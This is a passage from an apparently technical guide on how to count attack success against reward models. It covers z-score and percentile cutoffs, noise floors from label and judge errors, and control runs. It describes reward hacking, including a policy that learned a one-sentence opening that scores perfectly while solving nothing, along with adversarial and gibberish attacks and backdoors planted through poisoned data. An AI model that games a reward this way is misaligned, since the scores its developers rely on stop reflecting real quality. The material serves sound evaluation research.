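| Process reward model | 2024, no tokens | 2024, with tokens | 2025, no tokens | 2025, with tokens |
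|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

With a cutoff of 0.9, only the attack on the smallest model succeeds, and only with all 100 tokens. With 50 tokens, that model's average on the 2025 problems rose from 0.305 to 0.529, which Tiwari and colleagues still call substantial inflation. Counting any increase as a success would add the larger Skywork model, whose average rose by 0.06 on the 2025 problems. That rise seems too small to count, because the model's score changed with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.07 when the researchers reworded solutions to other problems without changing their meaning. An evaluator can use such edits to set a minimum gain for any reward model.

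An average of 0.924 doesn't show how many of the eight solutions scored above 0.9, so it is not a success rate. Tiwari and colleagues warn that Skywork and Qwen rewards are not directly comparable, because the models learned different objectives. A score of 0.9 from Skywork is a high estimate of eventual success, while the same score from Qwen is a sign that no step looked wrong.

The difference mattered when they trained a small language model on each reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while the share of correct answers peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the language model had learned to write a single opening sentence that promised to solve the problem and contained no wrong step. The Skywork run is plainly reward hacking, but whether it passes depends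 on which cutoff the evaluator applies, since the abstract describes the rewards as above 0.9 and the detailed results put that run only above 0.8.

Part of a high score can also come from style. On problems from the 2025 competition, the policy trained on Skywork averaged 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. After the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions, its average dropped to 0.472. They attribute that drop, 43% of the total gain, to style.

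### A strict rule in standard deviations

For reward models with unbounded scores, Bukharin and colleagues use a relative threshold in the stricter rule that they added to the pairwise one. The rule converts each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of ordinary responses. With $m_r$ and $s_r$ for the mean and standard deviation of the ordinary proxy rewards, and $m_g$ and $s_g$ for the gold rewards, an attack succeeds if

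$$\frac{r(x,a) - m_r}{s_r} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{g(x,a) - m_g}{s_g} < -1.96.$$

The proxy condition is easy to meet, since the attacked response only has to score above the average ordinary response. The gold condition therefore almost entirely determines which attacks count as successful. In the table, the standard rule is the pairwise rule with one partner, and the rates are for 128 test prompts. Adv-RM is the attack that Bukharin and colleagues designed.

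| Attack | Standard rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swapping (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
| Response taken from a different prompt (RRM) | 0% | 0% |
| Policy trained too long on the reward model | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

Synonym swapping ranks second under the standard rule but drops to zero under the strict one. The overtrained policy still has a few successes under the strict rule, but its rate is hard to distinguish from zero, with a standard error of 1.02 percentage points. Adv-RM's success rate doesn't fall, so its responses are both overrated and far worse than usual. On the training prompts, however, its rate fell from 99.3% to 92.9% under the strict rule.

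The fall from 18.8% to zero has two possible causes. The strict rule changes the required loss, and it also compares the attacked response with a distribution instead of the single ordinary response that the standard rule uses. The two columns therefore don't show what a modest requirement, such as half a standard deviation below the mean, would have given.

Bukharin and colleagues describe the gold condition as placing the response in the bottom 5% of ordinary scores, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, only 2.5% fall below their cutoff of −1.96. The 5% figure belongs to a two-sided test, which also counts the 2.5% above +1.96, and those unusually good responses are not successful attacks. A one-sided 5% cutoff would be −1.645, so the published rule is stricter than its description. An evaluator who copies it should report the cutoff along with the share of ordinary responses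 that actually fall below it.

The strict rule also doesn't specify which ordinary responses to use for the mean and standard deviation. They should be responses to the same prompt, since pooling all prompts would bring back the arbitrary offsets that z-scores are meant to remove.

### Where z-scores mislead

The 2.5% figure assumes that the evaluator knows the true mean and standard deviation. In practice the evaluator estimates both from a handful of samples, and a small sample often underestimates the spread. If scores are normal and the estimates come from $n$ ordinary responses, the z-score of one further ordinary response, divided by $\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, follows a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The evaluator can use this distribution to calculate the true share of ordinary responses below −1.96 and the cutoff that would bring that share back to 2.5%.

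| Ordinary responses per prompt | Share below −1.96 | Cutoff for 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.9% | −3.56 |
| 8 | 5.4% | −2.51 |
| 20 | 3.5% | −2.14 |
| 100 | 2.7% | −1.99 |

With four reference responses, an ordinary response meets the gold condition more than three times as often as the normal table implies. The attacked response also has to stay out of the reference set, because including it limits how far it can lie from the mean. The Grubbs test, which checks whether a sample's most extreme value is an outlier, includes that value in the mean and standard deviation. The formula for the test given by NIST, the US standards agency, implies that no value in a sample of $N$ can lie more than $(N-1)/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations from the mean. For a sample of five the limit is 1.79, so an evaluator who pools one attacked response with four ordinary ones can never record a strict success, however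 bad the attacked response is.

A tiny gold spread causes the opposite error. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, nearly every ordinary response is right, and their gold rewards might have a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacked response that scores 0.1 below their mean, perhaps because of a clumsy phrase, then has a z-score of −2 and counts as a strict success. A second condition can prevent this by requiring a minimum gold loss in points, such as 0.5 on the gold model's scale. The minimum can be chosen by reading pairs of responses with different gaps. The same gap can mean different things under different gold models, but a minimum in points is enough to exclude trivial losses when one gold model scores every response.

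When scores are skewed, a z-score no longer corresponds to a fixed share of responses. Checkable answers are the extreme case. If the language model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$ and a correct answer earns 1, the mean gold reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A wrong answer then has a z-score of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is below −1.96 only if $p$ exceeds 79%. If the model solves a problem half the time, a wrong answer has a z-score of −1 and never counts as a gold loss. If it solves the problem 80% of the time, every wrong answer counts, so 20% of its ordinary responses meet the gold condition. This is close to the worst case, because Cantelli's inequality implies that, for any distribution, at most 20.7% of responses can lie more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. For checkable answers, it is better to drop the z-score and count any wrong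 answer as a gold loss.

For scores with many possible values, a percentile avoids assuming a shape for their distribution. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace each response's reward with the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, counting ties as half. They prove that this share stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores. They also prove that, without ties, it is uniformly distributed over the base model's responses, so a cutoff of 0.05 marks the bottom 5% of them. They found that the relation between score and rank varied by prompt, so the same gain in points can move a response past many of the base model's responses on one prompt and few on another.

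Percentiles need more samples, though. An additional ordinary response falls below all $n$ references with probability $1/(n+1)$, so testing for the bottom 5% takes at least 19 references per prompt, and testing for the bottom 2.5% takes at least 39. Balashankar and colleagues used 100. Percentiles also don't measure how far a response falls below the lowest reference, so gibberish and a slightly worse answer can both be at the zeroth percentile. Requiring a minimum loss in points helps here too.

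### Requiring both conditions or one difference

Some evaluators prefer to subtract the gold z-score from the proxy z-score and set a single cutoff on the difference. The difference is easy to plot, but it mixes cases that the two-condition rule separates. With a cutoff of 1.96, a response with a proxy z-score of 3.0 and a gold z-score of 0.5 passes with a difference of 2.5, although its gold score is above the average for ordinary responses. A response with z-scores of −0.5 and −3.0 has the same difference and also passes, although its proxy reward is below average and training would not reinforce it.

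Bukharin and colleagues do threshold a difference, but they use it to collect training data for a more robust reward model. To find bad responses without paying for gold labels, they multiply a second reward model's score by a weight, subtract the result from the target model's score, and keep a response if this difference has a z-score above 1.96. The target's score must also exceed the average for ordinary responses to that prompt.

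Their ablation study, which removes one part of the attack at a time, shows how much the extra condition matters. The full attack had a strict success rate of 92.9%. The rate fell to 16.4% without the larger weight on the second model, and to 0% without the requirement on the target's score. The researchers had worried that searching for disagreement alone would find responses that both models rate highly, but to different degrees. These results concern searching for attacks, but they also apply to counting them. A large difference between the two models' scores is, on its own, weak evidence that the target reward model overrates a bad response.

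### A cutoff taken from clean outputs

Gold loss also needs a threshold when the reference is a single ordinary response rather than a set of samples for each prompt. Research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a language model through poisoned training data, has set this threshold using responses from a model without the backdoor. The researchers scored pairs of these clean responses with a clean reward model and recorded the differences. They counted an attack as successful if the clean response outscored the poisoned model's response by at least the mean of those differences plus one standard deviation, $\mu + \sigma$.

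Taking the cutoff from clean outputs is a good idea because it adapts to the scale of the reward model and to how much ordinary responses vary. However, one standard deviation above the mean is a lenient cutoff. If the clean differences follow a normal distribution, the share above $\mu + \sigma$ is $1 - \Phi(1)$, or about 16%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Those clean responses would count as successful attacks, so a reported rate of 16% would be no evidence of an attack. Under the same assumption, 5% of clean differences exceed $\mu + 1.645\sigma$. An evaluator with a few hundred clean differences can use their 95th percentile instead, without assuming a normal distribution.

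### One attacked response, two reward models

An absolute threshold and a relative threshold can give different answers about which reward model is weaker when the models' scores differ in spread. In this invented example, two reward models score the same attacked response and the same ordinary responses, and the ordinary responses' scores are normally distributed. The attacked response's gold reward is 2.1 standard deviations below the ordinary mean, so it meets the gold condition of the strict rule.

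| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ordinary responses | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation of ordinary responses | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Score of the attacked response | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| Proxy gain in points | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Proxy gain in standard deviations | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Predicted preference over an average response | 95% | 73% |
| Score above 5 | yes | no |
| Gain above 2 points | yes | no |
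| Gain above 1 standard deviation | no | yes |
| Gain above zero | yes | yes |

The two absolute thresholds count a success only against A, and the relative threshold counts one only against B. The choice between them depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the reward model picks the best of eight responses, one attacked and seven ordinary, the attacked response wins 17% of the time under A and 85% under B. The training algorithm that Zhang and colleagues use subtracts the mean score of a group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the attacked response would be reinforced much more strongly under B. B is more exposed in both uses, as the gain in standard deviations shows. Model A's 3-point lead looks large because A spreads all its scores widely, perhaps only because its training inflated them.

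### Plotting the rate over a grid

No single pair of thresholds is right for every purpose, so the evaluator should compute the rate for many pairs. Let $u_i$ be the proxy gain of attempt $i$ and $v_i$ its gold loss, both in standard deviations of ordinary responses to the same prompt. For a required gain $s$ and a required loss $t$, the success rate over $n$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR}(s,t) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : u_i > s \ \text{and}\ v_i > t \,\}.$$

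The denominator stays at $n$ everywhere, so the rate can only fall or stay level as either requirement rises. The ten invented responses from the first section give this grid:

| Required gain | Loss above 0 | Loss above 0.5 | Loss above 1 | Loss above 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Above 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Above 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Above 1.96 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

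The top left cell shows the rate under the sign-only rule, and the top right cell shows the rate under the strict rule. The rate falls from 60% to 30% once the gold loss has to exceed one standard deviation, so half of the successes had smaller losses than that. It then stays between 20% and 30% over most of the grid, until the required gain reaches 1.96. An attack like synonym swapping would have a rate above zero almost only in the left column, while Adv-RM's rate would stay at 100% along the top row.

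A heat map can show how the number of successful attacks changes with the thresholds for proxy gain and gold loss. With a few hundred attempts, steps of a quarter of a standard deviation make the map easy to read. If the gold judge only picks a winner, the map has a single column because only the required gain can vary. *WildReward* does something similar for ordinary preference accuracy, plotting it over a range of minimum score gaps along with the share of pairs that remain at each gap.

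An evaluator who reports a single success rate should choose the thresholds before running the attack, because the rates in this grid range from 10% to 60% depending on that choice. The required proxy gain can be based on the intended use. It can be zero if the concern is group-based training, which reinforces any response that scores above the average, and higher if the reward model selects the best of many samples.

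## Why reward models and gold labels disagree without any attack

Ordinary responses can also meet a success condition. If an evaluator takes two ordinary responses to the same prompt and treats one as the attacked response, that response will sometimes have the higher proxy reward and the lower gold reward. The pairwise rule then counts a success even though there was no attack. The reward model may have made a mistake, or the label may be wrong. The gold judge might give a different verdict on another run, or the two responses may be so close in quality that neither verdict is informative.

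### Two error rates in one number

Suppose a reward model picks the better of two responses with probability $a$, and a label names the wrong response with probability $e$. For checkable answers, "better" has an obvious meaning. For preferences, it means the response that most raters would choose. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

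$$P(\text{agree}) = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With $a = 0.85$ and $e = 0.25$, the reward model and the gold labels agree on 67.5% of pairs. The measured disagreement of 32.5% is more than twice the reward model's true error rate of 15%. The table divides 100 pairs among the four cases.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model right | 63.75, agree | 21.25, disagree |
| Reward model wrong | 11.25, disagree | 3.75, agree |

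In about two-thirds of the disagreements, the reward model was right and the label was wrong. Perfect labels would remove those 21.25 disagreements per 100 pairs but add 3.75 from pairs where the model and the label were both wrong, so the disagreement rate would fall to 15%. Only a better reward model could lower it further.

If the evaluator chooses before scoring which response to treat as attacked, the successes under the pairwise rule include half of the 32.5% of pairs where the reward model and gold label disagree, or 16.25% of all pairs. About 5.6 points of that come from the reward model overrating a worse response, and the other 10.6 come from wrong labels.

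An evaluator who knows $e$ can solve the formula for the reward model's true accuracy from the measured agreement $m$:

$$a = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

The formula also implies that even a perfect reward model agrees with these labels only 75% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes the general point that accuracy against the unobserved true label differs from agreement with human labels, and that many benchmarks have confused the two.

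The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that raters and the reward model make errors independently. If raters favour long responses and the reward model learned that preference from them, both will make the same mistakes. These shared mistakes raise agreement without improving accuracy, so the measured disagreement understates the reward model's error.

### From annotator agreement to label noise

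Nobody observes $e$ directly for human preferences. Researchers usually report how often two annotators agree, and many readers take the remainder as the share of wrong labels. That overstates the noise. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) derives the relation for two independent annotators: they disagree exactly when one of them, and only one, gives the wrong label. If both have error rate $e$, the disagreement rate is

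$$d = 2e(1-e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

Annotators who disagree on 25% of pairs therefore each have an error rate of 14.6%.

The 25% in the example above is a common experimental setting. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) mislabels 25% of its training pairs because human annotators often disagree about that much. Two annotators with that error rate would agree on only 62.5% of pairs, near the bottom of the 60% to 75% range the paper cites for human agreement. A 25% error rate is therefore realistic for a noisy dataset but too high for a carefully labelled one.

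Older datasets cover most of that range. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* cites 76% agreement for summaries and 73% for general instructions, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites about 63% for Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The formula gives error rates of 14%, 16% and 25% for these.

Newer datasets are harder to compare because they report other statistics. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The team calculated it after collecting three to five annotations per pair, keeping the three closest to each other and dropping pairs where even those three differed by more than two grades. The kappa also penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. It shows that the published labels are consistent,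 but not how often two people agree on an arbitrary pair of responses.

*Diffusion Reward Models* analyzes MultiPref, a dataset that keeps its repeated annotations, and reports that annotators preferred opposite responses overall in 45.6% of pairs. The chance of at least one dissenter grows with the number of annotators, so this doesn't mean that nearly half the labels are wrong. Four independent annotators who each err 14% of the time would split on 45% of pairs.

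More seriously, some of this disagreement isn't error. In the same analysis, 24% of the responses in HelpSteer2 received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. People who value different things will keep disagreeing however many of them a developer hires, and the pairs they disagree on may have no true label. How much annotators disagree also depends on the question. They were unanimous on 87% of MultiPref pairs when they judged harmlessness. An evaluator who asks a narrow question should therefore get a lower noise floor than one who asks which response is better overall.

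A reward model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Two annotators who each mislabel 16% of pairs independently agree on 73% of pairs, while a perfect reward model agrees with each of them on 84%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a case where models scored 67% against labels on which humans scored 57%. Reward models can also be more accurate than the labels they learned from. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* flipped 30% of the training labels at random, and most of its reward models kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy. The flips mainly moved the predicted preferences closer to 50%.

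### Judges that change their verdict

*The Coin Flip Judge?* shows how much noise an LLM judge can add. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared each of the study's 29 response pairs 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. The rate would be lower for pairs with a clear winner, because the study deliberately used closely matched responses. The study also ran the judges at the default temperature, which adds randomness, and shuffled the order of the two responses, so some of the disagreement reflects position bias.

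The instability was also uneven. The flip rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Some of that gap exists because the study sorted the questions by flip rate, but the median flip rate of 4% to 6% also shows that a minority of pairs accounts for most of the changes.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model give the same output every time, reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested newer judges at temperature zero, with ten reruns and a fixed response order. Pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro runs disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on one benchmark and 5.3% on another. Rates for other judges ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

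These rates can't be compared directly with the 13.6%, because Ayyagari measured how often two runs disagree, while *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how often one run departs from the majority. If a judge departs from its majority verdict with probability $q$ on a pair with two possible verdicts, two runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. On Ayyagari's measure, 13.6% would be between 14% and 24%, depending on how the changes are spread over the pairs. The newer judges are therefore steadier than a direct comparison of the published rates suggests, although they were also tested under easier conditions.

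Ayyagari found that Gemini's unstable verdicts almost never changed which language models ranked highest, because changes in both directions average out over hundreds of prompts. Judge errors do not average out when an attack success rate is low, because far more attempts can be wrongly counted as successes than as failures. Suppose an attacked response always has the higher proxy reward but is really worse in only 5% of attempts, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time. The measured rate is then $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 14\%$, nearly three times the true rate.

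Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote removes only the random part of this error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. The two judges' 50-trial verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs, and an equivalent rewording of the judge's prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. A judge can therefore be stable and still wrong, so low rerun instability sets only a lower limit on $e$.

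### Why near-ties cause most of the noise

The agreement formula treats every pair as equally hard, but a pair with an obvious winner and a pair of near-equals have very different error rates. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, let the chance of a correct label depend on the gap $\Delta$ between the two responses' true scores:

$$P(\text{label correct} \mid \Delta) = \sigma(\beta \Delta).$$

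$\beta$ measures the annotators' skill. When it is zero, labels are random, and as it grows, they approach perfect accuracy. With $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and annotators are right only 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 points.

The overall share of correct labels thus depends on both the annotators' skill and how widely the responses vary. In an example with normally distributed scores, Sun and colleagues calculate that the share rises from about two-thirds to 84% as skill and spread increase. They get 77.8% when the gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points and $\beta$ is 1. The table shows where the wrong labels fall in that case.

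| Gap between the true scores | Share of pairs | Error rate of labels | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 point | 38% | 38% | 66% |
| 1 to 2 points | 30% | 19% | 26% |
| 2 to 4 points | 27% | 7% | 8% |
| Over 4 points | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |

Two-thirds of the wrong labels come from pairs less than one point apart, where choosing the wrong response matters least. Changes in LLM judges' verdicts are similarly concentrated. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini changed its verdict at least once on about 13% of comparisons, and on those comparisons 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports on a judge that estimates the probability that a response meets a criterion. Over five runs, its verdict changed only in cases where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

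Reward models also make most of their ordering mistakes on close pairs. For two equally good responses, the reward model's preference and the label are both arbitrary, so if they are independent, they disagree half the time. Neither is meaningfully wrong, but the sign-only rule still counts a quarter of these pairs as successful attacks.

Allowing ties helps less than one might expect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models graded preferences with cutoffs on the score gap between two responses. In this model, an annotator rates a pair as approximately equal when the gap plus the annotator's random error falls between the two middle cutoffs. If these were at −1 and +1 points, annotators would call two equally good responses equal only 46% of the time, and would name each one the winner 27% of the time.

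### Correlated scores and the arccosine rule

When the gold reward is also a score, for example from a larger reward model, the evaluator can describe the disagreement with a single correlation. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy score difference and the gold score difference over many pairs of ordinary responses. If the differences are normally distributed with mean zero, they have opposite signs with probability

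$$P(\text{opposite signs}) = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}.$$

The formula can be derived geometrically. Two normal variables with correlation $r$ behave like the positions of one random point along two axes separated by an angle of $\arccos(r)$, where the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The signs differ when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos(r)$. Together they cover $2\arccos(r)$ of the full circle of $2\pi$.

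At $r = 0.7$, the proxy and gold rewards order 25% of pairs in opposite ways. A rule that fixes the attacked response in advance counts only the pairs where that response has the higher proxy reward and the lower gold reward, which are 12.7% of all pairs.

The same model gives the noise floor for stricter rules. For two independent responses to a prompt, the differences in proxy and gold scores have the same correlation as the scores themselves, so $r$ also applies when one response is compared with the mean of ordinary responses. The table shows the share of ordinary responses that have an above-average proxy reward but a gold score below average by more than each threshold, in standard deviations.

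| Correlation $r$ | Loss above 0 | Loss above 1 | Loss above 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 3.1% | 0.23% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 0.035% |
| 0.9 | 7.2% | 0.07% | under 0.001% |

At $r = 0.7$, the cutoff of −1.96 that Bukharin and colleagues use lowers the floor by a factor of more than 300. Few ordinary responses fall below that cutoff, and the reward model scores very few of those above average because their low quality is easy to detect. The sign rule also counts near-ties, where the two scores disagree most often. Real floors will be higher than those in the last column if the scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution or the reference set is small.

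The table casts doubt on some low success rates. For example, synonym swapping succeeds 18.8% of the time under the sign rule, with a standard error of 3.5 points, but ordinary responses would succeed 16.7% of the time if the proxy and gold scores in that test had a correlation of 0.5. The rate of zero under the strict rule is also consistent with ordinary disagreement, since ordinary responses would produce less than one strict success in 128 attempts. The comparison is rough because a text and its synonym-swapped version are much more alike than two independent responses.

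The correlation between the proxy and gold scores also doesn't show which score is less accurate. If both have a correlation of 0.85 with true quality and their errors are independent, the correlation between them is $0.85 \times 0.85 = 0.72$. They disagree on 24% of pairs, compared with 18% if the gold score were perfect. The product stays the same if the two correlations are swapped, so an evaluator needs outside evidence about the gold labels to estimate how much of the noise floor comes from each score.

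### What current reward models achieve

The best evidence of that kind comes from benchmarks with checkable answers. The Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), described by Frick, Li and colleagues in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, have two parts. The first contains 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, labelled as correct or incorrect. The accuracies below come from the comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026.

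| Reward model or judge | Human preference | Checkable correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 64.2% | 63.2% |
| Diffusion reward model, 8 billion parameters | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Correctness labels don't depend on taste, so nearly all of the shortfall from perfect accuracy in the last column comes from model errors. The shortfall is about as large in the human-preference column, so noisy labels can't fully explain the low accuracy there. However, the two parts contain different prompts, and the models may find one set harder.

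How much of the human-preference disagreement comes from the labels depends on what we assume about the annotators. The next table applies the formulas above to Skywork-Reward-V2's 70.6%, using four published figures for human agreement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* lists 66% agreement for Chatbot Arena, the source of these pairs.

| Assumed human agreement | Label error rate | Reward model's true accuracy |
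|---|---|---|
| 76% | 13.9% | 78.6% |
| 73% | 16.1% | 80.4% |
| 66% | 21.7% | 86.4% |
| 63% | 24.5% | 90.4% |

The measured disagreement is 29.4% in every row, but the reward model's true error rate ranges from about 10% to 21%. The Chatbot Arena figure gives an error rate near 14%, so slightly more than half of the disagreement would come from the labels. This estimate relies on the independence assumption and ignores that errors concentrate in near-ties.

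### Why benchmark accuracy is not the floor

Half of one minus the benchmark accuracy is an unreliable noise floor because it depends on which pairs the benchmark contains. For Skywork-Reward-V2, this estimate is 14.7% on PPE's human preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 93.7% for the same reward model on RewardBench, which gives an estimate of 3.2%. The first estimate is almost five times the second.

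A reward model can score high on a benchmark partly by using features that ordinary responses don't share. The HelpSteer3 paper notes that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred solutions put the final answer in a box and the rejected ones put it after a heading. The model can separate such pairs by format alone, but that doesn't help when every response comes from the same language model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that once accuracy on RewardBench passes about 80%, further gains often don't carry over to other benchmarks.

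The disagreement rate also depends on subject matter. *DualEval* (2026) measured how often two reward models predicted which response the human preferred on the same Chatbot Arena pairs. The public model was right on 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, and the proprietary model on 74% and 88%. An attack study whose mix of prompts differs from the benchmark's would have a different noise floor, even with the same reward model and annotators.

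Benchmarks also tend to leave out near-ties. *DualEval* used only pairs with a clear human winner, and HelpSteer3's developers dropped the most disputed pairs. They also paired responses from two different language models, which usually differ more than two samples from one model. An attack evaluation that follows the advice of the previous sections compares responses from a single model, so it includes close pairs again.

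Proxy and gold scores can disagree much more often when the responses vary less in quality. Suppose the gold scores are exact and the correlation between proxy and gold differences is 0.7 on a benchmark. If the responses in the attack study vary half as much in true quality, while the reward model's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.44. The share of pairs that the two scores order in opposite ways rises from 25% to 36%, and the floor for the sign rule rises from 12.7% to 17.7%, even though the reward model is no worse. To get a floor that applies to the attack study, the evaluator has to score unattacked responses from the same language model to the same prompts.

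## Running unattacked responses through the same count

A noise floor applies to an attack only if the ordinary responses go through the same steps as the attacked ones. Evaluators most easily forget the selection step, in which many attacks generate several candidates per prompt and keep the best one.

### The procedure

1. Use every prompt that the attacker tried, including those on which the attack failed.
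2. For each prompt, sample as many ordinary responses from the language model as the attack had candidates, with the same length limit and sampling temperature.
3. Apply the attack's own selection step. If the attacker kept the candidate with the highest proxy reward, keep the control response with the highest proxy reward.
4. Compare the kept response with the reference that the attacked response faced. The control responses, like the attacked one, have to stay out of the reference set.
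5. Shuffle the attacked and control responses together, remove anything that reveals their source and send them to the gold judge in one batch. A judge with a fixed version still changes some verdicts between runs, as Ayyagari found, so verdicts from an earlier run are a poor match.
6. Apply the counting rule with the same cutoffs and the same denominator.

The noise floor is the share of prompts on which the control response meets the rule. With 128 prompts and a floor near 17%, its standard error is 3.3 percentage points. When the gold judge is a model, repeating the procedure with new samples is an easy way to reduce this error.

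In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a control of this kind while training a small language model on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only reward. Every ten steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice, and they counted the wrong answers that followed a known hacking pattern and got the judge's approval. They counted a pattern as exploited only if, at two evaluations in a row, its rate was at least 5 points higher than before training, so the judge's initial errors never counted as hacking.

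They also ran a positive control, which tests whether the procedure can find an attack known to be possible. They rigged a judge to accept every answer that had no box around it, and the language model began exploiting this at step 150. Without such a check, a success rate of zero could mean either that the reward model is robust or that the experiment is broken.

### What each control isolates

Fresh samples from the ordinary language model measure how much proxy and gold rewards disagree without an attack, which is the noise floor. Other controls measure something narrower.

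The unedited original is a good baseline for attacks that modify an existing text, because it shows how often the text already met the success condition. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, inserted short strings into rejected responses from RewardBench and counted a success when a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4 or 5 out of 5. They report a success rate of 80.9% with the strings and 37.7% without them, so nearly half of the 80.9% may not be due to the attack.

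The design is worth copying, but the size of that difference is uncertain and the rates need checking. The 80.9% is an average of the best string's rate at each string length, while the control involved no selection. The paper also describes each rate as a share of 100 responses, which should give whole percentages, but all six rates equal 20 divided by the number of strings tested at that length, such as 74.1% for 27 strings and 64.5% for 31.

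The unedited original sometimes has a success rate of zero by construction. Tamber and colleagues attacked only pairs that the reward models had ranked correctly, so every error appeared after the edits. But a harmless rewording might also have flipped some of the closer pairs. The original is also useless as a control when a pairwise rule compares the attacked response with it, because the original would then be compared with itself and always tie.

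Scoring meaning-preserving paraphrases shows how much rewording alone moves the scores. *reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, systematically rewrites reward model inputs in ways that preserve the meaning or the ranking, and an evaluator could use such rewrites as controls. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording a correct solution barely changed its score from a process reward model, so few paraphrases should count as successful attacks there. For a synonym-swapping attack, the closest control is a set of random synonym swaps not selected by score. Any difference between the attack's success rate and the control's then comes from the search for high-scoring swaps.

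Zhang and colleagues count their gibberish attack as successful when a response outscores GPT-5's answer. They applied the same count to sequences of 2,048 random tokens to test whether the reward models give high scores to any strange input. The random sequences outscored GPT-5's answer 0.0% of the time on the Llama-based reward model, where their average score was −3.42, and 1.0% of the time on the Qwen-based one. The attack's success therefore depends on particular patterns of gibberish, which the attacker had to find.

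The 0.0% is not a noise floor. Random tokens fail because their proxy reward is low, but an ordinary response can meet a success condition when the reward model mistakenly scores it high. A reward model that scores random text at −3 could still prefer a mediocre ordinary response to GPT-5's answer on a fifth of the prompts. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to score a language model's ordinary responses against the same GPT-5 answers. The omission does little harm in their study, since no ordinary response is as bad as the gibberish, but a random-text rate of 0.0% would be falsely reassuring for a fluent attack.

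The study also includes a control that isolates the effect of training. One version of the attack scrambles a language model's tokens with a fixed permutation and trains the model to make the scrambled text score well. Before training, 9 of 800 scrambled responses (1.125%) succeeded. After training, all 800 did, so the permutation alone explains almost none of the result.

### When any of several tries may count

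Some studies count a prompt as a success if at least one of $k$ tries works. If each try meets the rule by chance with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the rate becomes

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

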